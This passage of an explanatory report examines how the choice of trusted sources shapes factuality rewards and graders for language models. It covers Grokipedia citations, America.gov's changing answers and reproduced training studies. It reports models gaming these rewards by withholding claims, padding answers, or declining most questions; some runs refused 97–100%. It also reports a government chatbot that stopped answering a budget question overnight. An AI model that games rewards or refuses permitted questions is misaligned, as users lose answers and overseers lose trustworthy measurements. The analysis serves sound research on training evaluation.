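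By 30 September, the first version would have been wrong for 198 days. If a model wrote two answers that differed only on this point, GRPO that divides by the spread would give the correct answer −1 and the superseded one +1, as in the screening example. A cache built in October 2025 would also have been out of date from December to March, then correct again without anyone changing it.

A notice on the December page would probably fix most of this, since the tests with outdated documents found that models can apply an expiry date when the text states one. But the agency would have to add it, and it has little reason to publicize a ruling against itself.

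The autism question is harder for a grader than the birth-dose question. On the birth dose, a grader needs to know which official act is in force, because such an act can change what the CDC recommends. Whether vaccines cause autism doesn't depend on any official act. Yet a grader following America.gov's stated rule would have changed its score for "vaccines do not cause autism" from 1 to 0 after the November edit, if the edited page was the newest, without any new study of the question.

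Published rules for conflicting evidence would help only a little. If the judge read both CDC pages, the claim would get no credit under VeriScore's definition and half credit under DREAM's. The safest answer under all of these designs is the one America.gov gave, that CDC pages disagree, because anyone can confirm it by reading them. A model trained this way might learn to describe official disagreement accurately and to stop telling people what the studies found.

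### Answers that changed overnight

America.gov's behaviour also changed for reasons with no visible connection to its sources. On the day of the launch, a user asked how many people would lose Medicaid and other services because of the president's budget law. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* reports that the chatbot answered with a figure from the Congressional Budget Office, which expects 10.4 million people to lose their health insurance by 2034. A day later it declined to answer, on the grounds that it doesn't offer political commentary or estimates of a law's effect on benefits. It had also stopped answering questions about whether there was widespread fraud in the 2020 election.

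The New Republic infers that officials altered the chatbot to protect the president. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports speculation about interference, but also that the chatbot kept debunking some of his other claims. The cause is unclear. An instruction to avoid politics could have come from caution as easily as from a wish to protect anyone, although it is hard to see why an official estimate of insurance losses would count as commentary.

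The Congressional Budget Office is an official source, and its estimate didn't change overnight. So a list of approved sources can stay the same while the answers people get from it change completely. The equivalent in a grader would be a filter that removes certain questions before training. Someone who audited only the corpus and the source ranking would miss it.

### How often assistants cite Grokipedia

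Commercial assistants search a much wider range of sites, and by the end of 2025 several were citing Grokipedia, which had launched that October. The Guardian put more than a dozen questions to GPT-5.2, then the model behind ChatGPT. The answers cited Grokipedia nine times, on subjects such as Iran's political structures, according to The Indian Express' summary of the tests, *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times*. Anthropic's Claude also cited it, on petroleum production and Scottish ales.

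ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when the Guardian prompted it to repeat misinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol or media bias against Donald Trump. It did cite Grokipedia on obscure subjects, and in one answer it repeated debunked claims about the historian Richard Evans's work as an expert witness. A dozen hand-picked questions can't show how often this happens, but the pattern is plausible because a search engine has many well-known pages to rank for a famous dispute and may have only a few for an obscure one.

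Larger counts come from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing data. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reproduces the ChatGPT figures that Ahrefs gave The Verge. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) gives Ahrefs's later count across several AI platforms.

| Ahrefs measure | Grokipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT responses that cite it, out of 13.6 million prompts | 263,000 (1.9%) | 2.9 million (21%), English edition | 11 |
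| Citations across AI platforms, March 2026 | 356,200 | 24.9 million | 70 |
| Estimated monthly page views from search | 1.3 million | 2.1 billion | 1,615 |

Wikipedia is far ahead of Grokipedia on every measure, but relative to the traffic that search engines send each site, Grokipedia gets about 23 times as many AI citations (1,615/70). Assistants' citations therefore don't simply reflect how popular sites are among people who use search engines. ChatGPT accounts for much of this, since Law found that it cites Wikipedia less than Google's AI products do but does not cite Grokipedia less.

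The counts also depend heavily on which prompts a company tests. The News International's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reports the marketing firm Profound's estimate that Grokipedia receives 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, a share that had been growing since mid-November 2025. Some gap is expected because Ahrefs counted responses and Profound counted citations. But even if every ChatGPT response carried ten citations, one Grokipedia link in 1.9% of responses would make up 0.19% of citations, about ten to twenty times Profound's figure. The two firms must be looking at quite different questions or periods.

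### What a citation of Grokipedia brings in

On most subjects, citing Grokipedia instead of Wikipedia probably makes little difference, because Musk had Grok copy hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles and add to them. Law compared 10,000 pairs of articles on the same subjects for similarity in meaning and found a median score of 0.83, against an average of about 0.62 for mismatched pairs. Because of the copying, a grader that searches the open web may also read two articles with the same origin and count them as separate support.

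The differences are concentrated in controversial articles. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta quotes an analysis by Alexios Mantzarlis of the publication Indicator, who used Wikipedia editors' ratings of sources. In the controversial category, 85.3% of Grokipedia's pages cite a source the editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's. Nearly 22% of Grokipedia's pages in that category cite a blacklisted source, compared with 2.0% of Wikipedia's.

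Grokipedia's articles also have more references, which explains part of the first gap. Law found an average of 68 external links in its reference sections and 40 in Wikipedia's. If each reference had the same chance of being unreliable on both sites, the extra references alone would raise 53% to about 72% (1 − 0.47^1.7). They would raise 2.0% only to about 3.4%, so the gap in blacklisted sources reflects a real difference in which sources the two encyclopedias accept. Whether that difference is a fault depends on how far one trusts the Wikipedia editors' list, which Grokipedia's supporters dispute.

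Some errors don't depend on which sources a system is told to trust. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), the founder of PolitiFact, recounts finding 32 mistakes in Grokipedia's article about him. A second article merged his career with that of a minor-league baseball player of the same name. Both articles carried the label "fact-checked by Grok". He also thinks Grokipedia finds details that Wikipedia misses and can add balance to articles that need it.

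Grok, which wrote the articles, also proposed many of the edits. Columbia Journalism Review reports that on 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. The batch of files released the day before mentioned him several times.

### An encyclopedia that stopped changing

Grokipedia then stopped updating without announcement. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions on those edits in the three months before their article appeared on 5 August. On the entry for ChatGPT, Grokipedia approved 12 edits on 24 April, the day they were submitted, and left every later one in the queue.

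DiResta and Robertson considered innocent explanations for the stall. Avoidance of sensitive topics didn't fit, because a second-division football club's page had stalled along with the political ones. A flood of spam didn't fit either, because 97% of the suggestions were factual updates, of a kind the system had previously accepted about three quarters of the time. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, in case the articles were changing out of sight, and found that the body text of every page was unchanged. In August the SpaceX page still omitted the company's stock market launch of 12 June.

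The record of earlier decisions was also unreliable. A mass rewrite on 14 March seems to have broken the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to, and the log began to list accepted edits as rejected. On the page for the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits now appear as rejections, although the article seems to contain them.

Adair reports that updates resumed in late September, so the freeze lasted about five months. Assistants had no obvious way to detect it. A source rating would have helped only if the rater had noticed the freeze and lowered the score. A preference for recent pages might not have helped. SourceBench gives full marks for freshness to a page updated within the last 6 to 12 months, so a Grokipedia article rewritten in March could have earned full marks in August while missing everything that had happened since the spring.

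Wikipedia can be out of date too, but anyone can see when an article last changed and dispute its content in public. This openness may matter more to a developer choosing a corpus than the average error rate, because it determines how quickly others find errors.

### News outlets and political lean

The available counts show much less clearly which news organisations assistants rely on. The media-software company Muck Rack found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude draw mostly on news stories and other outside material (Axios, 2025). That category combines journalists with influencers, customers and the general public, so it doesn't measure reliance on journalism.

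Ahrefs lists the sites that Grok cited most across 1.9 million US queries. *Business Insider* is 40th, with 0.5% of the citations to the leading sites. CNN is 49th with 0.3%, just below the medical database PubMed and the car-history service Carfax, and also below the hardware retailer Lowe's. The ranking covers all topics, so it mostly reflects that people ask assistants about shopping more often than about politics. An outlet with a tiny share overall could still supply most of the evidence on elections.

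Neither count sorts outlets by political lean. To do that, a researcher would have to separate the political questions from the rest and then choose a rating of outlets, and raters disagree. Even a clear lean could have several explanations, including which publishers block AI companies' crawlers, put their reporting behind a paywall, or license it to those companies.

### From citations to rewards

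It is tempting to treat citations as a trace of what a model's developer rewarded in training. Suppose 60% of an assistant's political citations go to outlets on one side. The odds of a citation going to that side are the odds that the search returns such a page, multiplied by the model's preference for citing it:

citation odds = retrieval odds × preference.

If an assistant takes 60% of its citations from one side (odds of 1.5 to 1), the imbalance could come from the search engine or the model. The search engine may return 60% of its pages from that side to a model with no preference, or it may return both sides equally to a model that prefers that side by 1.5 to 1. Distinguishing the two cases requires a record of the pages that the assistant retrieved but didn't cite.

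A model's measured preference for certain sources may not come from a training reward. It could come from pretraining text or from instructions the operator added later. America.gov runs on models that Google and xAI trained, and its answers on Medicaid changed within a day, so a new instruction or filter is a more likely cause than new training. A developer can also train a model with one search engine or a stored cache and deploy it with another. OpenAI told the Guardian that ChatGPT's search aims to draw on a broad range of sources and viewpoints, with safety filters for links associated with severe harms, but a grader used in training could follow quite different rules from the product's search.

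## What training on search-grounded rewards does to a model

The choice of trusted sources can change an answer's score without noticeably changing the model trained on those scores. To affect the model, the choice has to change the reward on enough training questions, and training has to change the model enough for the difference to show. Published training studies give some evidence on both points, but none was designed to trace the effect of a source choice from the scores to the trained model.

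### Rewards computed from Google results

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues built their reward on VeriScore. If an answer makes T claims and Google results support F of them, the reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB,

where B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Their main model uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, which turns off the term for detail.

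Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and the search results conflict on two of them. VeriScore counts those two as unsupported, so the first term is 18/21, or 0.857. Without the disputed claims, it would be 18/19, or 0.947. Leaving them out therefore adds 0.09 to the reward, almost as much as the 0.1 for an answer the judge prefers.

The same search results also shape the model before reinforcement learning starts. For each of about 3,000 prompts, the researchers generated ten answers, kept the one with the highest VeriScore precision, and trained the model to imitate it. This supervised stage alone raised precision by an average of 10.9 points across six test sets. The full procedure raised it by 23.1 points, from 45.0% to 68.1%, while the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0.

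The training behind those gains and the evaluation that measured them used different judge models, which guards against a model learning one judge's quirks, but both drew their evidence from Google. The paper has no human check of the answers and acknowledges that training against one verification system might bias a model towards that system's preferences.

The all-or-nothing contradiction check from Chen, Asai and colleagues gives "I don't know" the full reward of 1, because that answer contradicts nothing in the stored Google pages. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, they report that the share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the share of wrong short answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%.

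Most of that improvement came from the model making fewer claims. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed (8.8 before training and 8.6 after). On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. When the researchers made it guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. So the model had learned which claims to withhold but showed little sign of new knowledge. If the choice of sources affected the model through this reward, the first effect would probably be that the model stopped making claims those sources contradict.

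### Rewards computed from Wikipedia

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, do all their searching before training. They sample eight answers to each question from the base model, split them into claims, and check each claim against a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. They compile the supported claims into a checklist for that question, leaving out duplicates and unimportant items. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that later scores the truthfulness of new claims without looking anything up.

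During training, a judge marks each checklist item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it. With c, d and m as the three counts, the main terms are

recall = c/(c + d + m) and precision = c/(c + d).

The reward is a weighted sum of these two and the average truthfulness score, plus smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

Li and colleagues call the training "retrieval-free" and say its reward signals come entirely from the base model's internal knowledge. The candidate claims do come from the base model, but which of them count as knowledge depends on Wikipedia. If Wikipedia refutes a claim, the claim becomes a negative example for the truthfulness model, even if the base model makes it in all eight samples. The choice of source therefore still affects the rewards, but it is harder to see because no document appears in the training loop.

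The checklist also treats omission differently from the VeriScore reward. An answer that contradicts Wikipedia would score higher if it left out the disputed points, and higher still if it agreed with Wikipedia. For example, a checklist might have ten items, two of which give one side of a dispute. With the weights in the paper's checklist-only version (one third for recall, two thirds for precision), an answer that agrees with all ten scores 1.00, one that leaves out the two disputed items scores 0.93, and one that takes the other side on them scores 0.80.

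The paper reports that its method had the best balance of precision and recall among those it compares, on four sets of long-answer questions and with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. One of its measures, FActScore, also relies on Wikipedia.

*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wikipedia passages supplied with each question as evidence. Its reward is the sum of a score of +1 or −1 for the final answer, another for the format, and a factual term. For the factual term, a verifier gives each claim in the model's reasoning a support score h between 0 and 1, which is rescaled to r = 2h − 1 so that it runs from −1 to 1. The term is the average of w × r over all the claims, where w is a weight the paper calls reliability.

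### What FARCA means by reliability

The name suggests a judgement about sources, but w measures how much the verifier's verdict depends on one sentence. The program removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim, runs the verifier again, and calls the change in the rescaled score Δ. The weight is then

w = 1/(1 + e^(−(Δ − 0.16)/0.2)).

If the verdict stays the same after the key sentence is removed, the verifier may have been relying on how plausible the claim sounds. In a pilot test with human labels, Xie and colleagues found that three verifiers were more accurate on claims whose scores changed more after the removal.

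None of this detects a bad source. If a sentence in a passage gives a false birth year and the model repeats it, the verifier might score the claim at 0.95 with that sentence and 0.30 without it. Then Δ is 1.30 and w is 0.997, so the false claim gets almost full credit.

A claim with better support can get less. If two passages state the same fact, removing one sentence might lower the score only from 0.95 to 0.93. Then Δ is 0.04 and w is 0.35. In truth discovery, a second independent source makes a claim more credible, whereas here it makes the reward for that claim smaller. (These scores are illustrations, but the result follows from the formula whenever one remaining passage is enough to convince the verifier.)

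FARCA also gives the evidence a more direct route into the model than the other designs do. GRPO normally pushes every word of an answer up or down together. FARCA adjusts the push separately for the words that state each claim, to

(1 − w)A + w × r × |A|,

where A is the ordinary push. If the answer as a whole did badly and A is −1, the false birth year in the example still gets a push of about +0.89. Across training, 10.7% of the stretches of text that stated facts had their direction reversed in this way. One wrong page could therefore teach a wrong fact even through an answer that lost overall.

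Even so, the evidence check accounts for a fairly small part of the improvement. The table shows average scores on the paper's four hallucination tests, where higher is better.

| Model | Untrained | Answer and format rewards only | FARCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.9 | 23.2 | 25.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.5 | 18.0 | 20.6 |

About 70% of the gain on Qwen and 64% on Llama came without any check of the reasoning against documents. The stored answers also reflect source choices, so these percentages don't measure how much of the gain is independent of those choices.

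### How much the size of a reward gap matters

In theory, a small but consistent difference in reward could move a model a long way. Let β be the weight on the penalty for drifting from the original model. If training ran until nothing more could be gained, the odds of the model writing answer P instead of answer Q would change by a factor of

e^((reward of P − reward of Q)/β).

Chen, Asai and colleagues set β to 0.001 for their larger model, and Xie and colleagues use the same value. At that setting, a reward gap of only 0.002 would multiply the odds by about seven. The gap of 0.2 in the screening example would reduce the losing answer's probability to almost zero.

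Real training stops long before that point. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues train on each prompt once, with four answers per prompt. Chen, Asai and colleagues stop training if the score on any test of general ability falls by more than 10%. A model trained on the mammogram question only once, with four attempts, won't be pushed to either extreme on it.

A source ranking more plausibly influences the model through a pattern across many questions. If the corpus agrees with American health authorities on hundreds of prompts, the model could learn a general habit of following them and apply it to questions it never saw in training. The ranking shifts grades in the same direction each time, so its effects don't cancel over thousands of prompts the way the judge's random mistakes partly do.

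### Attempts to reproduce the gains

The reported gains have not held up well when other teams trained the models. *Only Say What You Know* used both Google-based rewards as baselines for its own method. The table gives average VeriScore F1 over five question sets.

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | No-contradiction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
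| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

Neither reward had a noticeable effect on the two smaller Qwen models, the ones Chen, Asai and colleagues trained. On biographies, Qwen3-8B went from 39.90 to 40.05. The different metric doesn't explain this, because halving the number of claims while keeping nearly all the correct ones, as in the original biographies, should clearly raise F1 for any reasonable target number of claims. Differences in prompts or tuning are more likely causes, and a team has less reason to tune a rival's method than its own. The gain of more than six points on Llama suggests that these rewards can work, at least from some starting points.

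The two rewards also led to average scores within 0.7 points of each other on every model, although they treat missing evidence in opposite ways. These averages can't show whether the two sets of models make different claims.

In their reproduction study, Amatya and colleagues ran the common tests on one base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and also rebuilt each of the five methods in its own paper's set-up. Only one of the five, the VeriScore reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, is among the four designs described here. The researchers could not fully reproduce any method's results, and on the common tests they found only two statistically significant improvements over the untrained model. One came from a model that had learned to answer in a few words. The other came from the VeriScore reward, which gained 0.017 in F1 on biographies once the researchers had filtered out irrelevant claims.

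The reproduction by Amatya and colleagues is weak evidence against the original result for the VeriScore reward. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, compared with 21.2 and 19.5 in the original paper. But the reproduction ran for 400 steps, about 11% of the published training, and updated a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The average reward was 0.704 over the first 80 steps and 0.718 over the last 80, with swings of up to 0.9 between batches. Since the model hardly learned to earn more reward, the run can't show what successful training on that reward would do. Amatya and colleagues say that it tests a tenth of the budget and not the method.

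They also argue that the reward encourages padding. In one of their examples, a trained model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. The factual term of the reward was 0.93 out of 1. The reward doesn't penalize padding, but it is less clear that training caused the habit. They found irrelevant but supported claims in 36% of this method's biographies, which is the low end of the 36% to 46% range across the methods that write long answers.

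But the same method's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, fell from 41.6% to 23.1%, and the rate at which the model declined to answer more than tripled. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy had occurred by the end of the supervised stage, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added little in any of the five methods. A developer tracing how a choice of sources influenced a model should therefore examine how the imitation examples were selected as well as the reward.

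### Does a gain depend on the corpus that produced it?

The FactAlign team trained its publicly released model using Wikipedia as evidence. In their reproduction study, Amatya and colleagues found that this model scored higher than the version without this training, by 2.68 points with web search as the evidence (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.15) and by 3.13 points with a December 2021 Wikipedia index.

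Much of the gain remained under web search, so training had probably made the model more careful in general rather than mainly teaching it to agree with Wikipedia. This is encouraging, though the questions are about particular objects and events on which Wikipedia and the web rarely conflict.

The choice of trusted source can also affect which model users get without affecting training, because developers usually train several versions of a model and release the one with the best scores. The untrained Llama model had a biography precision of 35.1% when judged against web pages, and the model trained on the VeriScore reward had 34.2%. Both figures fell by about 20 points when the models were judged against Wikipedia, and the trained model came out significantly ahead. A developer would therefore have released the trained model if they used Wikipedia but kept the untrained one if they used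 the web.

Most of that reversal probably comes from the difference in coverage. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims the web supported, while the web supported almost everything Wikipedia did. But selection would work the same way if the corpora differed in their views.

### What small effects imply

Training on these rewards barely changed the models in the reproduced runs, so it probably didn't pass on much of anyone's outlook. This should lower the concern about academic training on this scale.

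Average factuality scores can't settle whether training has changed a model's views, because they barely move when those views change. Suppose that 2% of a model's claims concern disputes, the corpus always takes one side, and training raises the model's agreement with the corpus on these claims from 50% to 90%. Anyone who asked about the disputes would notice a large shift, but the model's average precision would rise by only 0.8 points (0.02 × 0.4). That is smaller than the 1.5-point difference Amatya and colleagues found when they evaluated one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts.

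The reverse mistake is also possible, because a 20-point gain in precision could come entirely from the model leaving out invented dates and prizes, without any change in how it answers contested questions.

The most consistent effect in these studies is that models learn when to decline to answer. KnowRL, another of the five reproduced methods, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. A model that is right with probability p scores 3p − 1 on average by answering, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. If the gold reference gives one side of a dispute and the model gives each side half the time, answering scores 0.5 on average and declining scores 1. Four of the runs with this reward ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions, although a run with the paper's own settings and its supervised stage refused only 0.2%. With rewards like these,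 the choice of source might only make a model stop discussing a disputed subject, rather than lead it to adopt one side.

### Political lean in reward models trained for truthfulness

An older result suggests that a model can develop a political lean even when its training data contains no contested questions. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Suyash Fulay and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. The training data came from question sets such as TruthfulQA and SciQ, the fact-checking set FEVER, and simple true and false statements written by a language model. The reward models learned from stored labels and looked nothing up, so the study is more relevant to gold references than to search.

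The researchers then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pair giving a left-leaning and a right-leaning version on one topic. The reward models tended to score the left-leaning version higher, and the gap was larger in larger models. This lean was strongest on subjects such as climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Publicly available reward models trained on ordinary human preferences leaned the same way.

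This doesn't prove that truthfulness data are slanted, because a language model wrote the political statements and nobody matched the two sides for accuracy. A reward model that has learned to recognise facts should prefer a left-leaning sentence about climate if that sentence fits the science better. Facts give it less basis for choosing between two sentences that express different values about taxes. The variation between topics partly fits this explanation, but accuracy wouldn't as easily explain a preference on labour unions.

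The lean may also come from the text used to train the underlying models, with the truthfulness labels only bringing it out. Ordinary reward models lean the same way, which suggests this explanation. Fulay and colleagues checked the truthfulness data for political content and differences in writing style, and neither seemed to explain the result. They didn't train the same reward model on two sets of labels from different authorities, so their study can't show that the choice of source caused the lean.

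The models were small by current standards, and the study tested only the reward model, without training a chatbot on its scores. There seems to be no independent replication with newer models. Still, the study suggests that removing political questions from the training set may not be enough to prevent a political effect.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

The direct test would be to train one model twice and change only the list of sources. None of the studies described here does this, and there appears to be no published experiment elsewhere that does. In the closest comparison, Chen, Asai and colleagues kept the stored pages the same and changed the reward. The model gave wrong answers to 26.8% of PopQA questions when trained with their own reward and 43.6% when trained with a VeriScore reward. Changing the grading rule can therefore affect the trained model. It is an inference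 that changing the sources would too, and this inference is the last step in the argument that source choices carry views into models.

The existing studies would have been unlikely to reveal such an effect, because of the questions they use.

| Reward | Training prompts |
|---|---|
| VeriScore reward | About 4,000 synthetic prompts that call for facts |
| No-contradiction reward | Real chatbot conversations, filtered for checkable facts |
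| Wikipedia checklist | Forum questions, prompts about particular topics, and questions built from Wikipedia articles |
| FARCA | 2,000 questions that combine facts from Wikipedia, and 8,523 mathematics problems |

The papers report where these prompts came from and whether they call for facts, but not how many concern questions on which good sources disagree. The chatbot conversations and forum questions probably include a few, but the mathematics problems, which make up 81% of FARCA's training set, include none. The tests count supported claims or correct answers and don't record which side of a dispute a model takes.

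A proper experiment would need a few thousand training prompts on which two respectable source lists give different answers, mixed with ordinary factual questions. Both versions of the model would start from the same weights and use the same judge, prompts and settings. After training, researchers would ask each version about disputes that weren't in the training prompts, without supplying any documents, and record which side its answer favoured. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 390 such questions for each version. Each version would also need several training runs, since Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once and couldn't say how much results vary by chance.

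Before the full experiment, researchers could take the answers that a model writes during ordinary training, grade each group against both source lists, and count how often the preferred answer changes. This requires no extra training. If the preferred answer almost never changed, even on contested questions, the choice of sources would have little effect on what the model learns, and the full experiment would hardly be worth running.

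## Tests of ways to reduce dependence on one source ranking

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop a single list of trusted sources from deciding every disputed score. Most of the evidence comes from evaluations, in which a model answers questions or people rate its answers, without any training on the results. In the table, "no" means that none of the studies described here tried it.

| Proposal | Tried in training | Tried in evaluation |
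|---|---|---|
| Tell the model about each publisher | No | Yes, with models that answer questions |
| Reward answers for handling disagreement well | No | Yes |
| Reward agreement among people who usually disagree | Proposed | Yes, and X uses it to choose which notes to publish |
| Give references an expiry date | No | Partly, with dated documents |
| Leave contested questions out | Only as a by-product of filtering | Yes |
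| Score under several source lists | No | Two at a time |

The fix for repetition from Schuster and colleagues did involve training, but it aims to preserve a model's source ranking, not loosen it.

### Background on the publisher

A media background check is a short description of a news outlet's owners, funding, political leaning and record with fact-checkers. Unlike a single reliability score, it includes reasons, so a judge could trust a state broadcaster on train times but not on the state's army. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) introduced the idea after a popular chatbot denied war crimes based on a page from Syrian state news.

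Schlichtkrull tested background checks on 20 questions, using Google to find two disagreeing pages for each. GPT-4 answered from one page at a time, with and without a background check written by another model. Eleven researchers then compared the answers. They preferred the answer with the background check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one without it in 26. When asked which gave the better understanding of the topic, they chose the answer with the check 69 times and the one without it 56 times, with 95 ties. Schlichtkrull reports both differences as significant, but if the ties are left out of the second comparison, a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 28% of the time. Both questions also measure which answer readers prefer, which may not be the more accurate one.

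In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test against fact-checkers' verdicts on 611 claims. For each claim, GPT-4 had found pages on both sides among Google's top ten results. They tried three ways of using publisher information from the rating site MBFC: removing pages from low-rated outlets, moving passages from trusted outlets up the ranking, and adding background text about the outlets to the prompt. In a second version, a model wrote backgrounds for the outlets that MBFC doesn't cover.

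Adding the text to the prompt worked best. The table shows the best macro F1 score (0 to 100) among all methods that used backgrounds and the best score without them.

| Model | Without backgrounds | With backgrounds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 68.5 | 69.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-2 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | 71.5 | 73.9 | 2.4 |

Ge and colleagues report a 10-point improvement for LLaMA-3.1, which must be relative to a weaker prompt. Even the small gains in the table are biased in the method's favor, because they compare the best of 14 variants with the best of four. On the 287 claims where human annotators confirmed the conflict, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 2.6 points.

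The effect may be small partly because most misleading pages came from outlets with no bad reputation. The paper reports that MBFC flagged only 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable. The gains may also be partly circular. A background check can list an outlet's failed fact-checks, and if the list includes the claim under test, the model only has to copy the verdict.

The test says little about contested questions, because Ge and colleagues kept only claims with a clear verdict.

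Background checks are also hard to write. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) provides a public store of 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets, so researchers can compare methods on the same evidence without paying for searches. Eight models reproduced 24% to 30% of the facts in MBFC's own reports. Access to the store raised that share by at most 3.1 points and lowered it slightly for one model. The measure is somewhat harsh, since MBFC's reports scored only 84% when Schlichtkrull compared them with themselves.

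The models did particularly badly on local news. For 71% of the local outlets in their sample, two annotators rated the models' texts no higher than 1 out of 3 for informativeness. One model wrote that there was no public record of *The Jackson Sun*, a local paper, failing a fact-check, but the same is true of any outlet that nobody has checked. A judge that reads such a text might trust a national paper over the local one about a town council meeting that only the local reporter attended.

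The objection to this approach is that the background text has an author too. MBFC's volunteers wrote the reports that serve as the standard here, and Nichols and colleagues added every outside page that those reports cite to their store. A model therefore loses points when it departs from MBFC's view of an outlet. Schlichtkrull concedes that checking the background would need another background check, and so on, and concludes that the method can establish trust only for someone who already trusts some sources. Unlike a bare score, though, the background text lets a reader who disagrees with MBFC about an outlet see whether MBFC's complaint concerns the outlet's ownership, politics or errors, and discount the parts that don't matter for the question at hand.

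### Rewarding how an answer handles disagreement

When sources disagree, a grader could reward an answer for naming who holds which view. "Screening should start at 40" and "screening should start at 50" contradict each other, but "the US panel recommends 40" and "England's health service invites women from 50" can both be true. A judge can check each of the attributed claims against its own source without deciding who is right.

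In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this. They collected 458 questions with their Google results, and expert annotators labelled how the results for each question differed. Each type of difference has its own appropriate kind of response, and a judge model checked whether the answer was of that kind. The last three columns give the percentage of appropriate responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode with an ordinary prompt, when it first had to guess the type of difference, and when the researchers told it the type.

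| Type (number of questions) | Expected response | Ordinary prompt | Guesses type first | Told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict (161) | Answer directly, without hedging | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information (115) | Combine the answers, without presenting a debate | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Conflicting opinions or research (115) | Summarise the debate neutrally | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
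| Outdated information (62) or misinformation (5) | Prefer the current or accurate source | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |

The failure in the third row barely affects an ordinary support score. With the ordinary prompt, the retrieved pages supported 96.2% of the factual sentences in an average answer from this model, yet on disputed questions it usually gave only one view or leaned heavily towards one. The judge seems adequate for grading how answers handle disagreement, since it agreed with people on 89 of 100 examples. However, part of the improvement in the last column comes from the test's design, because the model can infer from the type what the judge will look for.

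The danger is false balance, where an answer presents a settled question as a debate. The table shows a mild case, in which guessing the type first raised the score on disputed questions by 37.1 points but lowered it by 3.7 on questions without a conflict. For a developer whose questions were all of these two kinds, the method would raise the average score only if more than 9% of them were disputed (3.7/(3.7 + 37.1)). Cattan and colleagues chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so the disputed share in ordinary use could easily be lower.

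A training grader would also have to identify the type on its own, and the best model matched the annotators' label on only 65.3% of questions. Some of those mistakes would matter a great deal because the label affects which answer is rewarded. For example, if the grader labels the difference between the two sets of CDC pages on vaccines and autism a conflict of opinion, it rewards an answer that presents both sides. If the label is outdated information, it rewards agreement with the revised page. If the label is misinformation, it has to decide which page contains the misinformation. Choosing the label therefore requires most of the judgement that a source ranking would have supplied.

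The same problem arises in deciding which views deserve a mention. Cattan and colleagues want a neutral summary of the authoritative perspectives in the sources, so someone has to decide which perspectives are authoritative. A view that the search didn't return is left out even though no one rejected it.

### Agreement among people who usually disagree

X's Community Notes lets users attach short corrections, called notes, to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X publishes a note only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, written when the site was still called Twitter and the feature Birdwatch, describe the scoring model. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n, where 1 is helpful and 0 is not, as

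μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

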